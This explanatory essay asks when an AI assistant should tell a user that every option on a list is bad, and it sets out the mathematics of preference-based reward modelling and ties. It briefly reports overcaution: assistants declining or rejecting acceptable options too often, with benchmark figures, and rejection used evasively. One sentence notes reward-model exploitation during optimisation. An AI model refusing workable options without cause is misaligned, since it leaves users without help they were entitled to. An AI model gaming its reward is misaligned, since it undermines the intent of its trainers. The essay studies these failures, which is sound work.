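# When an Assistant Should Say That Every Option Is Bad Instead of Ranking Them

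## The question, and how assistants learn from human judgements

A homeowner with a leaking roof asks an AI assistant to rank three repair quotes. One contractor would lay new shingles over rotten boards. Another has no insurance and wants full payment before starting. The third does sound work but charges about three times what the job should cost. The leak is small enough that a tarpaulin will hold it for a few weeks. The assistant could rank the quotes correctly, with the expensive contractor first, and the homeowner might then sign a contract she should have turned down. A more useful answer would tell her that none of the quotes is worth taking, explain why, and suggest that she cover the leak and ask around for others.

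When should an assistant answer like that, and can the usual ways of training assistants teach it to? Both questions depend on the difference between relative and absolute judgement. A relative judgement says which of several things is better. For example, "The third quote beats the first" could be true whether both quotes are excellent or terrible. An absolute judgement measures one thing against a standard, such as whether it is acceptable. That standard is the acceptance threshold, the quality something must reach before the judge accepts it. The threshold depends largely on the outside option, which is whatever remains if the user turns down everything listed. For the homeowner, that is the tarpaulin and a further search. If rain were coming through the bedroom ceiling and no other roofer worked in the county, the same expensive quote might well be worth taking.

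An assistant rejects the list when it says that the user should choose none of the listed options. It can still rank them in case the user has to pick one. If the homeowner's insurer only pays these firms, for example, the assistant can add a conditional ranking, such as "If you must sign one of these, the third is the least bad." The assistant makes an invalid forced choice if it picks a listed option when none is valid, and it over-rejects if it turns down a list that contains an acceptable option.

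### How human verdicts reach the assistant

Assistants learn most of their habits of answering after the initial training on text. A model trained only to predict the next word may continue a request for roofing advice in any plausible way, including with more questions from other homeowners. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the remedy that later developers adopted, and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

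About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. They first wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate on about 13,000 prompts. This model then generated several responses to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and the contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, with each pair showing which response the contractor preferred.

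The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one of the responses. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the training data was rather noisy.

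Reinforcement learning came next. The assistant wrote responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimisation algorithm made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This stage used no human labels, so the assistant could learn about people's wishes only through the score. The algorithm also subtracted a penalty when the assistant drifted from the imitating model. Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that without this penalty, an assistant maximising the score may find and exploit the reward model's errors.

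Developers vary this sequence. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N leaves the assistant unchanged, generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Many developers now also add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, as *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes in its outline of a typical pipeline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still describes the core sequence as demonstrations, then comparisons, then a reward model, then optimisation.

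Assistants are trained on comparisons between responses, rather than scores for each one, mostly because comparing is easier for people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. People took three to five seconds per pair. In some domains, the researchers found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores, and equally useful for learning what they wanted. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training methods, says that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Bista mentions that people also calibrate scores differently, so one person's 5 is another's 6.

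### What a labeller can record

Developers have tried a good many labelling forms. These are the common ones:

- Pair: the labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, sometimes with a note of how much better.
- Ranking: the labeller puts several responses in order.
- Tie: the labeller marks two responses as about equally good, at whatever level.
- "Neither": the labeller marks that no response shown is acceptable.
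- Rating: the labeller gives a single response a score, for instance from 1 to 7.
- Thumbs up or down: the labeller approves or disapproves of a single response.

Pairs, rankings and ties are relative judgements, while the "neither" label and thumbs up or down are absolute. A rating is also absolute in form, but someone has to set a threshold before a 4 out of 7 counts as acceptable or unacceptable.

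Developers collect absolute judgements fairly often but seldom train on them. The InstructGPT labellers also rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, but the reward model learned only from the comparisons. According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The "neither" label is rarer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, labellers could choose one of six grades of preference between two responses or select "Neither response is valid".

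Developers can also supply the absolute judgement from outside the preference data. Bista imagines an assistant that advises computer network operators. The operators compare pairs of recommendations, such as rerouting traffic aggressively or shifting it gradually, and the assistant learns which kind they prefer. A separate rule checker rejects any recommendation that breaks a hard limit on delay or data loss. If both recommendations break the limit, the comparison still produces a winner, but the checker rejects it. This works when someone can write down the limit in advance, which is much harder for roofing advice.

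### Bad responses and bad options

The labeller judges responses, which are texts the model wrote, while the assistant judges options, which are the things a user asks it to choose among. Either may face a set in which everything is bad, and the two situations are easy to confuse.

Suppose a labeller compares two responses to the homeowner. One puts the uninsured contractor first because he is cheap. The other puts first the crew that would lay shingles over rotten boards, because it can start tomorrow. Both responses are poor, but if the labeller can only mark which is better, the chosen one enters the data as a preferred answer, with no record that both were bad. Training on this pair slightly strengthens the assistant's tendency to give a ranking when asked for one.

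If one of the responses instead tells the homeowner to take none of the quotes, that response is good even though the quotes are as bad as before. A labeller will probably prefer it, and an ordinary pairwise comparison is enough to record that preference. The labeller makes a relative judgement between two responses, but the preferred response contains an absolute judgement about the quotes. Pairwise data can therefore teach an assistant to reject every option in a list without a special label.

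Both responses can also be bad when the user's options are good. If the quotes are good but both responses misread the prices, the labeller should reject both responses, even though the right advice to the homeowner is still to take one of the quotes. A "neither" label on a pair of responses is therefore not evidence that the user's options were bad.

Much therefore depends on whether the labeller sees a response that rejects the list. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the choice of responses to compare determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If the rejected responses are all obviously bad, for example, the data may teach the model about format but not about subtler qualities such as truthfulness. In the InstructGPT work, most of the compared responses came from the model trained to imitate human-written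 demonstrations. If those demonstrations seldom reject a list, that model will seldom do so either, and labellers will seldom have the chance to prefer such a response. A "neither" label would at least record that something was missing from the pair, though it would not show what.

Even when such a response is among the candidates, labellers may not prefer it. The homeowner asked for a ranking, and a labeller who takes her literally may decide that the response ignored her instruction. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to infer the intent behind a prompt, which helps, but a labeller also has to know enough about roofs to see that the quotes are bad.

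The best evidence that ordinary comparisons can teach a model to decline comes from work on teaching models to say "I don't know", which Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey in *Know Your Limits*. Two of the teams they cover found that imitation training can make models decline questions they should have answered. Both used direct preference optimisation to correct this, with pairs that favoured answering when the model knew the answer and declining when it did not. Another team trained a reward model on preferences about factual accuracy and optimised against it. *Know Your Limits* also warns that preference data favouring declining can make models decline too often. It seems reasonable to expect that pairs in which a response rejects every option on a list could likewise teach a model to do so, and could make it do so too often. But rejecting a list is a different behaviour from declining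 for lack of knowledge, so success with one may not carry over to the other.

### Rejection, abstention, refusal and ties

An assistant that gives the homeowner no winner may be doing any of several things:

| Answer | Ground for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the list | The assistant knows enough to judge every option unacceptable | "Don't sign any of these; get more quotes." |
| Abstention | The assistant lacks information it needs | "I can't tell without knowing what each price includes." |
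| Refusal | The request itself is harmful | The user asks which contractor would best help fake an insurance claim, and the assistant won't say. |
| Tie | Two options are about equal | "There is little to choose between the first two." |

Some researchers draw these lines differently. Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly, as the refusal to answer a query, and trace it to the query, the limits of the model's knowledge, or human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give an example of each. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A question about who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie* has no answer because the novel does not exist. A model should refuse a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door for safety reasons.

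Kirichenko and colleagues set aside refusals based on policy or safety and study questions that have no definite answer. In one example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The assistant should hold back because it needs that fact, whereas it already has the facts it needs to judge the roof quotes. Rejecting the whole list makes a definite claim about the options, which can be wrong in a way that an honest "I don't know" cannot. However, the paper's definition of abstention also includes responses that point out "unanswerable aspects of the prompt", which might well cover rejecting a list. A model's abstention score is therefore a doubtful guide to whether it can reject a list.

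Tie labels cause a similar confusion. A prompt template in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025) has a model choose the more relevant of two objects and reply "none" if it prefers neither over the other. That reply records a tie, although it looks like a rejection of both objects. The instructions for an AI judge in *Skill-RM* (2026) allow a tie both when two responses are equivalent and when there is too little evidence to decide, so the label doesn't show which was the case. Christiano and colleagues kept these cases apart. Their labellers could call two clips equally good or say that they were unable to compare them, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data. The judge cannot record that both items were bad in any of these schemes.

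The difference between abstaining and rejecting matters because the user has to do something different in each case. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difference in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. For example, a group may be looking for an apartment with one preference still unsettled. If the same apartment is best however they settle it, the assistant should recommend that apartment without asking. If the best apartment depends on the answer, it should ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, more questions about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. The benchmark has 4,320 such problems about apartments, meetings, object allocation and partner matching, and exact solvers determined the right decision for each.

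OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of the problems, and it recognised all 720 that no option could satisfy. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have taken an acceptable action that was available. The same was true of 468 of the 551 errors made by Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet. Both models were thus much better at spotting trouble than at recognising that there was none, and with a list of roof quotes this tendency would lead them to reject acceptable ones. The test is easier than the homeowner's question in one respect, because its prompts stated the requirements and listed a change of requirements as one of the permitted replies. The homeowner set no budget and asked only for a ranking, so the assistant has to work out what would make a quote good enough.

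## When no option on the list should be recommended

An assistant should reject a list when the best option on it is worth less to the user than the outside option. If the options are worth v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and the outside option is worth v₀, the condition is max(v₁, v₂, v₃, …) < v₀. The assistant only needs to check the best option, because if that is worth less than the outside option, the others are too.

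Suppose that the tarpaulin will keep the house dry all winter and that the homeowner can have the roof done in spring for a fair price of $500. Waiting until spring counts as $0. The expensive contractor wants $1,500, so she would pay $1,000 extra to have the roof finished now. If a finished roof over the winter is worth $800 to her, his quote is worth −$200. The uninsured contractor might take her money and disappear, so suppose his quote is worth −$500. The crew that would shingle over rotten boards comes last at −$900, because someone would have to tear off its work. All three quotes are worse than waiting, so she should wait until spring.

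Now suppose the tarpaulin is failing and waiting until spring would do $1,500 of damage to her ceilings. Waiting is worth −$1,500 and the expensive quote is still worth −$200, so signing it leaves her $1,300 better off than waiting. Even the worst quote now beats waiting. The three quotes still rank in the same order, and she would still be better off with a fairly priced roofer. But if the assistant told her only that all three quotes were bad, she might take that as advice to wait, which would be an expensive mistake.

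The verdict also depends on guesses about the user. The expensive quote fails by only $200, so she should take it if a finished roof is worth $1,100 to her rather than $800, or if the contractor lowers the price below $1,300. No plausible correction of that kind would make the crew that covers up rot worth hiring. An assistant can therefore firmly reject that crew's quote while describing the expensive one as only slightly too expensive.

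### When the user can keep looking

Instead of signing or waiting, the homeowner can ask a fourth roofer for a quote. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows when that kind of search is worthwhile. Weitzman imagines a set of closed boxes, each holding a reward of unknown size. The searcher knows the odds for each box and pays a fee to open one. She can stop at any point and keep either the best reward found so far or a fallback she had from the start. For the homeowner, the closed boxes are quotes she hasn't asked for yet, the fee is the trouble of getting one, and the fallback is waiting until spring.

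Weitzman gives each closed box a reservation price, or reservation value, z. A searcher would be indifferent between stopping with a guaranteed reward of z and paying to open the box with z as a fallback. If rewards don't lose value with delay, z is the value at which the fee for opening the box equals the average amount by which its contents exceed z, counting any shortfall as zero. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

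Suppose another quote costs the homeowner $40 in time and phone calls, and that its value to her is equally likely to fall anywhere between −$1,000 and $1,000. The chance that it beats z is (1000 − z)/2000. When it does, it beats z by (1000 − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain, which has to equal the cost:

(1000 − z)² / 4000 = 40

So (1000 − z)² is 160,000, 1000 − z is 400, and z is 600. When her best option is worth $600, another quote gives her a one-in-five chance of an improvement averaging $200, which is worth exactly the $40 she pays for it. If her best option is worth less than $600, she should get one more quote. A sound repair done now is worth $600 to her if it costs $700, so she should hire a good, insured roofer on the spot at $700 or less and keep looking if the price is higher.

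Being able to search also raises the value of the outside option. If one more roofer is available, asking him and falling back on waiting is worth $210 on average, an expected gain of $250 minus the $40 cost of the quote. If there are plenty of roofers like him and no hurry, the search is worth the full $600. She would need five quotes on average, costing $200 in total, to find one above the threshold, and quotes above it are worth $800 on average.

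Some options are therefore better than waiting but still not worth accepting today. Suppose the homeowner has a quote worth $300. If it stays open, she should keep it and ask another roofer, and the assistant should tell her so rather than call the quote bad. If it expires tonight, she should take it if only one other roofer is available, because $300 is more than $210, but let it go if there are many others.

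Weitzman notes that the cost of a search includes the cost of going without the thing while searching. Suppose rain does $450 of damage while she waits for each new quote. The cost of getting a quote then rises from $40 to $490, and the same equation gives a reservation value of −$400. The expensive contractor's quote, at −$200, is well above that, so the assistant should tell her to sign.

The user can also use reservation values to decide where to look first, which is sometimes not the option that looks best on its own. In one of Weitzman's examples, a firm can develop either of two technologies. The first would save it 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second would save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and it costs more and takes longer to develop. Judged alone, the first project is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. Yet the firm does slightly better by trying the second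 first, because a success ends the search and a failure leaves the first project available. An assistant suggesting alternatives might also start with a long shot, such as a neighbour's brother-in-law who used to be a roofer, if asking him takes little effort.

Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher can return to earlier finds, has no binding deadline and learns nothing about unopened boxes from the ones she opens. Real searches often break these assumptions. Three terrible quotes might mean that every roofer in the county is busy, in which case a fourth is likely to be terrible too. Few users could supply the numbers the rule requires, such as the probability distribution of local roofing quotes, but an assistant usually needs only a rough idea of how much harm a delay would do and how much prices for that kind of job vary.

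### Cases that call for a different answer

Sometimes the user can't reject every option, or would be foolish to. For example, a patient with an illness that is fatal if untreated may be offered three treatments, all with miserable side effects. The assistant can acknowledge that all three are hard to bear, but it should then help the patient choose one, because going untreated is worse. The same reasoning applies to moral dilemmas in which someone also dies if the user does nothing.

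Factual questions are simpler when none of the listed answers is correct. If a student asks whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, Melbourne or Perth, the assistant should answer Canberra. It doesn't need to estimate an outside option, because the best of three wrong answers is still wrong. A conditional ranking would rarely help, unless the student has to choose an answer on a faulty quiz and wants to know which one the teacher probably meant.

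In other cases the options may all be good, but the user hasn't given a criterion for choosing among them. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of two students competing for a scholarship, one with a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, the other with an 8.7 and severe need. A committee could score each student as α × grades + (1 − α) × need, with both measures on a common scale. The first student wins if α is high and the second wins if it is low, but the question doesn't include a value for α. The assistant shouldn't reject both students, who may be excellent candidates. It should ask what the scholarship is for, or say which student wins under each weighting.

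Venugopal conjectures that an assistant facing such a question can't always be correct, unbiased and decisive at once. This follows almost entirely from his definitions. He counts an answer as strongly correct only if it follows from the facts in the prompt, and he considers prompts whose facts don't settle the answer, so naming either student can't be strongly correct, whether or not it is biased. His practical advice is still useful. The assistant can answer directly if the facts settle the matter, ask for a criterion if none is given, give conditional answers if several criteria are plausible, and recommend with stated assumptions if the user needs a decision. He also warns against calling the options equally good, since that is also a claim about their value and may have no more support than picking one.

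Whether every option is bad also depends on a criterion, but the assistant doesn't always need to know exactly which one. The crew that would shingle over rotten boards is a poor choice whether the homeowner cares most about money, safety or speed, because the roof will soon need doing again. If every option is worse than the outside option however the user might reasonably weigh such priorities, the assistant can reject the list without asking about them. If the verdict depends on how the user weighs them, the assistant should ask or state its assumption.

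In the last case, the assistant doesn't know enough about the options. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. "None of these is worth taking" is an answer too, so if it is wrong, it is worse than no answer. An assistant that can't tell whether the quotes are any good should therefore say so rather than reject them to be safe.

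The assistant should also try to get the information it lacks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of telling the user that the label is unreadable and asking for the name of the medication. It disapproves of guessing ibuprofen or replying only "I can't answer that."

### What a full answer contains

A good rejection gives the homeowner more than the verdict. It might read:

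> I wouldn't sign any of these. I'm assuming the tarpaulin is keeping the water out and you can wait until spring. If it isn't, my answer changes. The first crew would cover rotten boards, the second contractor has no insurance and wants all the money up front, and the third does good work at about three times the normal price. I'd ask a few more roofers and accept a sound repair from an insured firm for up to about $700. You could also ask the third contractor to lower the price. If you have to choose from these three today, I'd take the third, then the second, and avoid the first.

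The verdict comes first, so that a hurried reader doesn't mistake the ranking for a recommendation. The standard for judging the options comes next. Here it is a comparison with waiting until spring, which the homeowner is best placed to correct because she knows whether the ceiling is wet. OpenAI advises its models to state an assumption the user can correct when a question would waste the user's time, and to ask first when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. In the case of the leak, a stated assumption is enough if the homeowner will read the answer before acting on it, but an assistant that is about to send refusals to all three contractors on her behalf should ask first.

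The assistant should give specific reasons for rejecting each quote, because some faults may be fixable. The third contractor can lower his price, and the second might agree to be paid on completion, although he would still be uninsured. Such changes are often the best alternatives to the listed options, since they take only one phone call. With the $700 figure, she knows when to stop looking, which she wouldn't know if the assistant only said "get more quotes."

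The conditional ranking comes last, in case the assistant has misjudged her situation. She may have a reason to sign today that she didn't mention, such as a buyer coming to see the house. The ranking takes only a sentence and saves her from having to ask again. But it can do harm if an option on the list is dangerous. If a user lists three household chemicals to mix for a stronger cleaner and every combination gives off poisonous gas, the assistant should not name the least poisonous as a fallback.

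### What developers tell their models

OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request runs against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. In a guideline called "Highlight possible misalignments", it tells its models to help with the task at hand in most situations. If the conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, they should briefly say so and can suggest another course of action. Once the user understands the concern, they should go along with the user's choice.

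One of OpenAI's worked examples comes close to rejecting a list. A user on ChatGPT's free plan is short of money, curious about upgrading, and mostly wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved reply offers to summarise both plans but favours the current plan over the upgrade, adding that the free one may still serve the user well.

The honesty rule is probably the most relevant one for lists. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission when an assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant that judges all three quotes unacceptable but returns only a ranking would seem to be doing this. Users and developers can override the honesty rule only by explicit instruction, and a request to rank the quotes is not an instruction to hide that they are bad.

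Developers who build on OpenAI's models can limit what the assistant says when it rejects every option. In one example, an online shop has told its assistant not to mention other stores, and OpenAI wants the assistant to comply. The assistant could presumably still tell a customer that none of the shop's tents will survive a winter in the mountains, but it couldn't refer him to a competitor.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates. The first, in December 2025, mainly added principles for teenage users. The second, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant here because someone who asks "Which of these should I hire?" often assumes that one of them is worth hiring.

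Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar advice about disagreement. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is mistaken, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way.

Models don't always meet the targets set in such documents. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec. That score covers everything from safety to handling conflicting instructions, so it gives little idea of how often the models reject a list of bad options.

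### Objections to rejecting the list

Some would object that the user should set the acceptance threshold. The homeowner knows how much she minds a tarpaulin on her roof, and she may prefer an overpriced repair now to worrying about the roof all winter. On this view, the assistant should describe and rank the quotes and let her decide whether any is good enough. OpenAI says it aims to maximise users' autonomy.

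The objection is a good reason for the assistant to state its standard and defer to hers, but a weaker reason for it to keep quiet. She can still sign the expensive quote after hearing that it looks like a bad deal, and she will be better informed when she does. If the assistant only ranks the quotes, she has to work out for herself that the top one is poor, which she may be unable to do if she knows nothing about roofs. The objection is much stronger where the standard is a matter of taste. If a couple ask which of three names would suit their daughter best and the assistant finds all three ugly, it should help them choose, because it has no knowledge that they lack.

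A second objection is that the assistant should supply a ranking because the user asked for one, and often it should. Someone who asks for a ranking of the ten worst films of the 1990s isn't looking for a good film. Others want to see how the options compare before they decide anything. Economists make a similar distinction in discrete choice experiments, which ask people to choose between hypothetical products or services, such as two medicines with different prices and side effects. According to Campbell and Erdem, in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments*, researchers who want to predict how many people would take up a new treatment need to let participants decline every option. If they only want to learn how people trade one feature against another, a forced choice may be enough. An assistant can likewise consider what the user wants a ranking for. If the user is about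 to act on it, whether the top option is acceptable matters at least as much as which option it is.

A rejection with a conditional ranking gives the homeowner both the warning and the ranking she asked for. If she replies that she knows the quotes are poor and wants them ranked anyway, the assistant should rank them. Strict formats make it harder to include a warning, because a program that expects three names in order may fail if it receives a paragraph of advice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a translation of some code and wants only valid JavaScript back, but doesn't say where the code will run. The approved reply states its assumption in a code comment, so the output is still valid. Similarly, if the ranking format has a notes field, the assistant can put the rejection there. If it doesn't, the assistant should probably return the ranking, and it would help if the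 developer added a way to answer "none".

Rejecting every option can also be evasive, and this objection is harder to answer. Telling someone to keep looking sounds prudent and is difficult to prove wrong. People also avoid choices this way. Campbell and Erdem list many reasons why participants in choice experiments opt out, and several have little to do with the quality of the options. Some people prefer what they already have even when the alternatives are clearly better, and others want to avoid a difficult trade-off or have no strong opinion. When people opt out because they are undecided or indifferent, researchers learn nothing about how attractive the other options were. An assistant might pick up a similar habit, particularly if its training penalises a wrong pick more heavily than an unnecessary rejection.

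Venugopal replies that not every refusal to choose is a failure, because some questions don't contain enough to settle an answer. That is true, but it is a better reason to ask for a criterion than to declare every option bad. A better safeguard is for the assistant to say what it would accept. If it says, "I'd take a sound repair from an insured firm at up to about $700," it commits to something the homeowner can check. If she then calls eight roofers and the cheapest sound quote is $1,100, the assistant was wrong about the market. It should lower its estimate of what further searching is worth and tell her that $1,100 now looks reasonable, since paying it is still $200 better than waiting.

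## Why comparisons, rankings and ties cannot record that everything is bad

Suppose each of the homeowner's three quotes were worth $300 more to her, so that their values rose from −$200, −$500 and −$900 to $100, −$200 and −$600. The order and the gaps would stay the same, but the best quote would now beat waiting, so she should sign it. Someone who knows only how the quotes compare with one another can't tell which situation she is in.

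Labellers' comparisons of the assistant's responses also leave out the level, meaning how good the responses are overall, as opposed to the gaps between them. Reward models can't recover the level from such comparisons, although some uses don't require it.

### Pairs and rankings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response to a prompt x a score r. The probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is

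P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). If W is the response the labeller chose and L is the other one, the training loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

and training looks for scores that make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose a labeller compares two responses to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, both responses are good and deserve scores of 1 and 0. On the second, both are bad and deserve −1 and −2. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the predicted probability that she picks the better response is the same, σ(1) = 0.731, and so is the loss if she does, 0.313. A reward model that scored the bad pair at 1 and 0, or at 101 and 100, would fit her choices equally well.

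The general proof takes one line. Add any number c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, where c(x) may differ from one prompt to the next:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x leaves every probability and every loss unchanged, so comparisons between those responses can't show which c(x) is right, however many a developer collects. The loss also pushes the winner's score up exactly as hard as it pushes the loser's down, so it doesn't lower the pair's average score when both responses are bad.

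Rankings of more than two responses have the same gap. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a labeller as choosing the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))]

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give this order a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Scores of −3, −4 and −5 give the same probability, because adding a constant c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by exp(c), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, includes a proof of this for rankings of any length. A ranking of nine responses gives much more information about the gaps between scores than a single pair does, but it still leaves the constant c undetermined for each prompt.

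A different formula would not recover the level. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that replacing σ with a normal curve gives the older Thurstone model. This changes the probabilities slightly, but they still depend only on the difference between the scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar start from the comparisons without assuming any underlying scores. The preference information in the data is then the probability that one response beats another, given the prompt and the fact that these two were compared. That probability can be 0.731 whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

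A second paper by the same researchers, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), makes it possible to see what the scores measure instead. Developers often build a pair by generating N responses, taking the best as the winner and pairing it with some other response. If the loser is an independent draw from the same model, the ideal score is

r(x, y) = log [P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)] + c(x)

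P_base is the probability that the model writes response y, and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N draws. When each individual response is rare, the ratio P_best/P_base is close to N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the model's responses to that prompt that are worse than y. Apart from c(x), the score therefore depends only on y's percentile among those responses. With N = 4, a response better than 90% of the others gets about 1.07, and one better than half of them gets about −0.69. These numbers are the same whether the model nearly always answers the prompt well or nearly always answers it badly.

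Developers set the zero point of reward scores by convention. Because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, Ouyang and colleagues added one to InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' own example answers scored zero on average. The same constant applies to all prompts, so the separate c(x) for each prompt is still undetermined. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes scores that fluctuated a great deal during training, which led the developers to add a term to the loss that pulls scores towards zero. If such a penalty grows with the square of each score, two responses with a gap of 1 incur the smallest penalty when they score 0.5 and −0.5. The good pair and the bad pair from the example would then get identical scores.

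### Models that allow ties

A labeller may well call two equally bad responses a tie, so adding ties to the data might seem to help. Statisticians have two standard ways of extending the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties, both from around 1970. In what follows, λ = exp(r), where r is a response's score, so a higher score means a larger λ.

Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge can't perceive small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. Their model has a parameter θ, which is at least 1:

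P(A beats B) = λ(A) / [λ(A) + θλ(B)]

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) λ(A) λ(B) / {[λ(A) + θλ(B)] × [λ(B) + θλ(A)]}

With θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Davidson wanted the odds between the two responses, leaving ties aside, to stay as they are in the Bradley–Terry model. His version makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(tie) = ν√(λ(A)λ(B)) / [λ(A) + λ(B) + ν√(λ(A)λ(B))]

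Adding c to both scores multiplies each λ by exp(c). In both models this factor cancels, so the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the scores. The cancellation is easiest to see in Davidson's model after dividing the top and bottom by √(λ(A)λ(B)). If d is the difference between the scores,

P(tie) = ν / [exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν]

With ν = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

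| Pair | Scores | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and slightly less good | 1 and 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Bad and slightly worse | −1 and −2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Two excellent responses | 3 and 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two terrible responses | −3 and −3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The parameter ν sets how often equal responses tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 2ν where the formula above has ν, so in that version equal responses tie half the time when ν is 1. In Rao and Kupper's model, they also tie half the time when θ is 3.

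The chance of a tie can depend on how good both options are. In tournament chess, strong players may draw with each other more often than weak players do, and *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) presents a model that allows for this. If good responses also tied more often than bad ones, a tie would be some evidence that both were good. But a developer would need an independent measure of quality to learn how ties vary with it. Even then, a tie would suggest that both responses were good when the labeller meant that both were useless.

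### Training on tied pairs

Ties are useful in training for other reasons. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that if labellers who would have called a tie have to choose, and do so at random, half of the ties go to the worse response and the gap between the scores looks smaller than it is. In Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.77. Letting labellers record ties removes this bias. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with a tie model beat ordinary fine-tuning on data in which language models had labelled the ties, but they had no human-labelled ties to test it on. Their correction makes the estimated gap more accurate but does not determine c(x).

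Chen and colleagues built tie models into direct preference optimisation. For one translation task, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they chose as ties the pairs that an already trained model could barely separate.

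Adding tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation worsened results on two translation tasks and on summarisation. With either tie model, the assistant performed about as well as it did when trained on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the original model. It also got better at recognising ties. Under the Rao–Kupper rule and the weakest of three penalties for drifting from the original model, it recognised 72% of held-out ties when trained with the tie model, compared with 33% when trained only on clear pairs.

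The team selected tied pairs only by how close their scores were, so two garbled translations qualified just as two fluent ones did. Training pushed the gap towards zero in both cases. This is sensible if the aim is to stop an assistant from inventing differences, but it doesn't teach the assistant to avoid garbled translations.

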